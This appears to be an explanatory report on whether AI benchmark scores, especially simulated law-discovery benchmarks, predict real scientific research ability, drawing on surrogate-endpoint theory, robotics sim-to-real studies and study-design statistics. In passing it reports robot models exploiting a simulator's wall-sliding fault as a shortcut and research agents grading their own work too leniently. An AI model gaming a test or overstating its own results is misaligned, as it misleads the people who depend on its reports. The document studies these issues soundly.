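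In a sample of the changes, authors merged 95% themselves, usually with nobody else's approval, so a merge shows that the author was satisfied, not that the code was good. The study also covers only changes whose descriptions name the model, about 1% of the merged changes made with Anthropic's coding tool.

Hua measured an outcome with no upper limit, the number of changes merged per week. After the upgrades, it rose by 2.4% relative to developers who did not switch (interval −4.9% to 10.2%). This is little evidence of a large gain, though a modest one is possible.

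Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, Fable 5 may solve harder problems, as the benchmark indicates, but those problems are rare in everyday work. A laboratory that used agents only for routine analysis could also gain little from the newer model. The extra ability would be more valuable to a laboratory stuck on a problem no earlier model could solve.

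### Discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics provides strong evidence that models can make real discoveries. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. One was that a program needs at least about *n*² steps to tell whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The new method needs about *n* to the power 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.

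The successes extend to theoretical physics, where Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Results like these meet a much higher standard than a merged code change or a paper that satisfies a list of conditions. AI can do original research in mathematics, even if *Into the Unknown* could be read as showing that it cannot.

Benchmark scores did provide some warning of the research results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that a new version of the benchmark showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, with Fable 5 in the lead. The results on the Riemann hypothesis and the two assumptions followed in the autumn. It would have been right to take the rising scores as a sign of rising research ability, as in claim (b).

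The scores were less useful for predicting when discoveries would come, or from which model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped to solve long-open problems, so in this case some of the discoveries came before the published score. A benchmark with a top score of 98% can also show almost no further progress, even if the next model can prove much harder theorems.

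Two other gaps prevent a proper test. The model that refuted the two assumptions was internal, so outsiders cannot compare its benchmark scores with its discoveries. And developers announce the problems their models solve but rarely list the ones the models fail to solve. Without a record of failures, nobody can calculate each model's success rate and check whether it rises with the benchmark score.

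### Why cheap checking matters

A mathematician can check a proof without an experiment, and a computer can check one written in a suitable formal language. A model can therefore succeed in mathematics even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one, and a reliable checker will find it.

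The same success rate is much less useful in a laboratory. Suppose an agent proposes 500 explanations for a disease and five of them (1%) are right. Each of the 500 needs an experiment, which might take weeks. If the experiments confirm 80% of the right explanations and, by mistake, 5% of the wrong ones, they will confirm four right explanations and about 25 wrong ones. Only about one in seven of the confirmed explanations would be true.

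A checker also makes up for the most common fault that *Into the Unknown* found in agents, which was that they checked their own work too leniently. The experiments in that paper ran on computers, so agents could repeat them fairly easily, but no program could decide whether an analysis supported its conclusion or whether the agent had tested everything it should have. Experiments that are easy to repeat are therefore not enough if an expert still has to judge the result.

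Training may widen the difference between fields in how well benchmark scores predict research results. In mathematics, a program that checks answers during training can apply the same standard used in research, at least for problems with a formal proof. Skills learned this way should carry over to research more easily than skills learned in a simulated laboratory.

A scientist can test a law proposed from real data by taking new measurements, which is often easier than judging a whole paper but more expensive than running a proof checker. Because of this expense, a laboratory may be able to test only one proposed law, in which case the relevant DiscoverPhysics score is the pass rate for a single attempt. The higher rate for five attempts is relevant only if the laboratory can test all five.

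## What a study of transfer would need

To test claim (c), that gains from training carry over to research, a developer could start with three copies of one model. The first gets reinforcement learning on finding laws in simulated worlds. The second gets an equal amount of reinforcement learning on unrelated work, such as office tasks, and the third gets no further training. All three then attempt the same problems, ranging from new simulated worlds to open research questions.

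The copy trained on office tasks is the active control, so it should be trained with the same command format and time limits as the law-discovery copy. If the law-discovery copy still does better on research problems, the difference probably comes from what it learned about discovery. Comparing each trained copy with the untrained one shows whether the extra training improved or worsened performance.

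Chance also affects training, so two copies trained in the same way will differ somewhat. If their success rates on research problems have a standard deviation of 3 points, two single training runs could differ by 8 points by chance. Testing each copy on more problems would not reduce this margin, but using four training runs of each kind would cut it to about 4 points.

### From new worlds to open problems

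The easiest problems are new worlds of the kind the model practised on. Training would have to exclude both the test worlds and any similar ones. When Chandra and colleagues used the DiscoverPhysics world *hubble* to test written lessons, they also kept the agent from practising on *ether*, because the two worlds' laws have the same structure.

The next problems come from a different kind of world. In SciGym, which Murphy describes, an agent has to use a limited number of experiments to find the missing reactions in a biological network. Skill at choosing experiments might help, but knowing a list of force laws would not.

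Testers would then use real datasets with known answers. The answers should be unpublished, so that no copy can recall them. Testers could also reverse the evidence in some datasets, as Zhang and Li did, to check whether the copies' answers depend on the data.

The hardest problems are open research questions, which experts judge without knowing which copy did the work. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) offers a good model of blind testing from robotics. The people running the robots did not know which control program was in use, and the programs ran in random order from matched starting positions. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those. Experts judging research papers would disagree far more often. They might also recognise a copy by its writing style, so the papers should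 have a standard format. The experts should also guess afterwards which copy wrote each paper, because guesses much better than chance would show that the test was not blind.

The researchers should decide before the study what will count as transfer. One possible rule uses the law-discovery copy's success rate minus the control's, with a 95% interval. An interval entirely above zero counts as evidence of transfer, and one entirely below 10 points counts as evidence against a large transfer. A gain of 3 points with an interval from 1 to 5 meets both conditions, so the transfer would be real but small. An interval from −5 to 15 meets neither and leaves the question open.

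| Problems | If there is a clear gain | If the study rules out a large gain |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds of the same kind | The model learned more than the answers to its practice worlds | It mostly learned those particular worlds |
| Worlds of another kind | It learned something about experimenting in general | Its new skill is mostly limited to forces and particles |
| Real data with known answers | The skill works with real measurements | The skill depends on clean simulators or on choosing the experiments |
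| Open research problems | Claim (c) holds for this training | Claim (c) mostly fails for this training, whatever the other results |

The researchers should also state in advance that the open problems are the main test. With four sets of problems, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one will show a false gain, and a developer could then advertise that one. The cheap tests can still come first, because there is little reason to pay for expert judges if training brings no gain even in new worlds of the same kind. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) recommends a similar order for medical AI, modelled on the phases of clinical trials.

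### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the most developed theory of when one measurement can stand in for another. A trial that waits for patients to die or have heart attacks can take years, so researchers often use a quicker measure, called a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure is a successful example. According to *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993), trials had amply shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so makers of new blood-pressure drugs only had to show that the drugs lowered it. A benchmark score is also a surrogate when a developer uses it in place of research results.

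Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defines a surrogate by what it lets researchers conclude. If a test finds no difference between treatments on the surrogate, that must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. Prentice turns this into two main conditions, which in simplified form are

P(T | S, x) = P(T | S) and P(T | S) ≠ P(T),

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and x is the treatment. For AI agents, the left-hand condition means that agents with the same benchmark score have the same chance of research success, however their developers trained them. The right-hand condition means that the score carries some information about research success.

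The invented model that trained on simulated worlds breaks the left-hand condition, because it solved fewer laboratory problems than its score predicted.

Whether a measure is a valid surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice points out that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a law-discovery score might be a good surrogate when developers compare amounts of general training but a poor one when they compare amounts of practice in simulated worlds.

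These conditions require the surrogate to capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls "probably unrealistic". Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that the conditions are hard to verify and match Prentice's definition only when the outcomes are yes-or-no. Training can change many things about an agent's research that a law-discovery benchmark does not measure, such as how honestly it reports results, so even a useful benchmark will probably fail to meet these conditions.

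The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a surrogate that failed. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo. The table shows the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

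| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Every patient in the trial had already improved on the surrogate, yet those who stayed on the drugs died about two and a half times as often as those who did not. Extra heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. A law-discovery score could likewise predict research ability among ordinary models but poorly predict what happens when a developer trains a model directly for the score. Such training could even do harm, as it sometimes did in Xi and colleagues' experiments.

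CAST is also a warning against reading too much into a failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the CAST result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Similarly, if one set of simulated worlds brought no gain in research, a more varied set might still bring one.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Doctors treated extra heartbeats because they thought the beats could lead to death, but a benchmark score does not lead to discoveries. The score and the discoveries both come from the model's abilities, so whether gains carry over depends on which abilities the training changed. Models are easier to test in one way, because two copies can attempt the same problem, while a patient cannot take both the drug and the placebo over the same ten months. But CAST randomised 1,727 patients, and a developer may be able to afford only a few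 training runs.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that developers of AI products need evidence across many product changes that the changes which improve test scores also improve results for users. Meeting Prentice's conditions does not provide this evidence. Schultzberg proves that the conditions can hold within every experiment even though, from one change to the next, the effect on the test does not help predict the effect on users. The effect on the test can also predict the effect on users across changes when Prentice's conditions fail within experiments.

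A transfer study with one training method provides only one data point, so it could show that the method works but not that methods with larger benchmark gains produce larger research gains. Schultzberg examined 183 past experiments by the website Upworthy and found only a weak relationship between test effects and real effects. Under the paper's decision rule, Upworthy would have had to test every change on real users.

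### Testing a simulator by its predictions

Robotics researchers have already compared several training methods in simulation and in reality. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine models to steer a robot to a target. The models differed in what they could sense and in the simulator settings they trained with. The researchers scanned a real room, built a simulated copy, and ran every model in both, for 810 runs in total. They call the correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient.

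With the settings of a 2019 public competition, the coefficient for success rates was only 0.18. Almost every model succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The main cause was a fault in the simulator. A simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, while the real robot stopped, and the models had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut.

Turning off the sliding and choosing the best noise setting raised the coefficient to 0.844. That figure is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that worked best for the same nine models. Even without this problem, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.97. The best setting had no noise in the robot's movements. Real robots never move perfectly, so making the simulator more realistic in this respect did not make it more predictive, at least with their model of the noise.

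A similar study of law discovery could use a laboratory bench with magnets, springs and a camera, which an agent controls through the same commands as a simulated copy. The study might find an equivalent of sliding, such as an agent trained on the worlds of Wiemann and colleagues learning to rely on the law being short. That habit would fail on a bench where friction and stray magnetic fields also matter.

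Later simulators have reached higher correlations. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt real scenes from short videos in *PolaRiS* and report an average correlation of 0.9. They also measure how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each model, they find the largest difference in real-world performance between it and any model that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these differences. Swapping two nearly equal models therefore adds little to the average.

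X Square Robot's *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84. It keeps its training scenes separate from its test scenes so that developers cannot simply train for the test. Its best model's success rate fell from 53.9% in familiar conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

Even when a simulator's scores correlate highly with real-world results, optimising against it may not improve real performance. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences from reality can make it hard to turn gains on a simulated measure into real ones. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, cites a robot-control program that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts at a task in simulation and 47 of 50 on a real arm.

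### How many problems the study needs

Suppose the control copy can solve 40% of open problems and the law-discovery copy 50%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, while limiting false alarms to 5%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of problems:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)²

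Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' results on the same problem. If the two copies get different problems, ρ is zero and N is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 problems for each copy. A slightly different textbook formula gives 388.

If both copies attempt the same problems, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and the study needs fewer.

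| Design | Different problems | Papers to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems for each copy | 770 | 770 |
| Same problems, ρ = 0.3 | 270 | 540 |
| Same problems, ρ = 0.5 | 193 | 386 |
| Same problems, ρ = 0.7 | 116 | 232 |

On a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15, close to the row for ρ = 0.5. Copies of one model might agree more often than that. But each pair still takes two runs, as Abuelsamen points out, so at ρ = 0.5 pairing cuts the number of problems by three quarters and the number of papers by only half.

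If two experts each spend three hours on every paper, 386 papers take about 2,300 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. That total covers only papers from the law-discovery copy and the control, as the untrained copy could skip the open problems to save money. Finding 193 suitable problems would also be hard, since *Into the Unknown* had only 15.

With 15 problems, the study could detect only a very large gain. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) explains that to detect a difference, the exact paired test needs at least six problems that only one of the two agents solves, and it must be the same agent each time. Six out of 15 is a lead of 40 percentage points. Even 60 problems are too few to detect a small gain reliably. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that its own comparison on 60 tasks would have detected a true improvement of 5 points only about 8% of the time.

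Smaller gains require far more problems to detect. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 765 shared problems at ρ = 0.5. A study with 193 problems would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so finding no difference would rule out a 10-point gain but not a 5-point one.

Experts could instead read the two papers on each problem side by side and choose the better one. If their true rate of preferring the law-discovery copy's paper is 65%, about 85 problems would be enough. But their choices would not show whether either paper was good enough to accept. Giving credit for partial success can also reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen cites a robotics comparison that needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring and only 18 with graded scores. However, an agent could earn partial credit for tidy methods without finding anything.

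A study can also stop early if the result becomes clear, provided its statistical test allows for repeated looks at the data. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes one such test that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods.

### Different uses need different evidence

A laboratory choosing among current models needs real results from a range of them, to see whether those with higher benchmark scores do better. It does not need a transfer study. Jain and colleagues' measure of ranking mistakes would suit this comparison, because a laboratory loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal models.

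A developer choosing training tasks needs results from many training methods. Even then, random error in measuring both benchmark gains and gains in real science can make the relationship between them look weaker than it is. In an example from Schultzberg, changes in the test score explain 60% of the variation in real effects, but appear to explain only 24% when the measurements are noisy. A developer who did not correct for the noise might abandon a useful benchmark.

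Forecasters need to know how much of each rise in scores came from practice on similar tasks, and how well that practice carries over to real science. Suppose scores rise by 20 points in a year, 12 from practice in simulated worlds and 8 from general training, and a transfer study finds that the practice carries over a tenth as well as the general training. The forecaster should then count the year's progress as about 9 points (8 + 12 × 0.1). Training methods change, so the study would need repeating every few model generations.

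Safety thresholds require the most evidence, because a correlation does not identify the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A test could rank every model correctly and still underestimate all of them. It could also predict ordinary performance well but not the behaviour that matters for safety. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, simulated and real results correlated at 0.91 for completing tasks but only 0.09 for breaking safety rules.

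If a developer treats a low score as a sign of safety, the important error is a capable model that scores low. Suppose researchers found 20 models that could do advanced research, and all 20 scored above the threshold. The true share of such models that score below it could still be as high as about 14%. The developer would therefore need evidence besides the score, such as the model's own attempts at real research.

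The evidence can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Schultzberg points out that once a company trusts its test and stops measuring real results, it can no longer tell whether the two still agree. The remedy is to keep checking a random sample of decisions. A developer could do this by also sending some low-scoring models for the full expert test.

### Cheaper evidence

Before paying for a full study, benchmark designers could compare two groups known to differ in research skill. Experienced experimental scientists and students with similar mathematical ability would try the same simulated worlds. With 25 people in each group, the study would have about 80% power to detect a large difference (0.8 standard deviations). Jansen and colleagues tested scientists in DiscoveryWorld but no comparison group, so their results do not show whether scientific training helps there.

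If the scientists did no better than the students, the benchmark would probably be missing much of what people learn from years of research. If they did better, that would support the benchmark, but less strongly than the opposite result would count against it, because the scientists might simply know more physics and models may solve the worlds differently. Neither result would test claim (c), because the comparison wouldn't involve training a model.

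Another way to save money is to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some tasks both ways and use the average difference between the results to correct the simulated success rate. For example, if a robot succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated tasks, and on the 50 tasks run both ways its success rate is 15 points lower in reality than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 45%. This method let them use 20% to 25% fewer real trials.

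Simulated results would probably save almost no real trials in law discovery. At best, the share of real trials saved is the square of the correlation between simulated and real results on the same problems, so saving 25% requires a correlation of at least 0.5. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 for GPT-6, which would save less than 1%, although their two versions also used different kinds of score.

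Developers may learn more from models they have already trained. Many keep earlier versions trained on different mixtures of tasks. They could test these versions on recent real datasets and compare those with the same law-discovery score but different amounts of practice in simulated worlds. If the versions with more practice did worse on the real data, the score would fail Prentice's condition for that kind of training. This could not replace a randomised study, because the versions would differ in other ways too. But it would need no new training and no expert judges.
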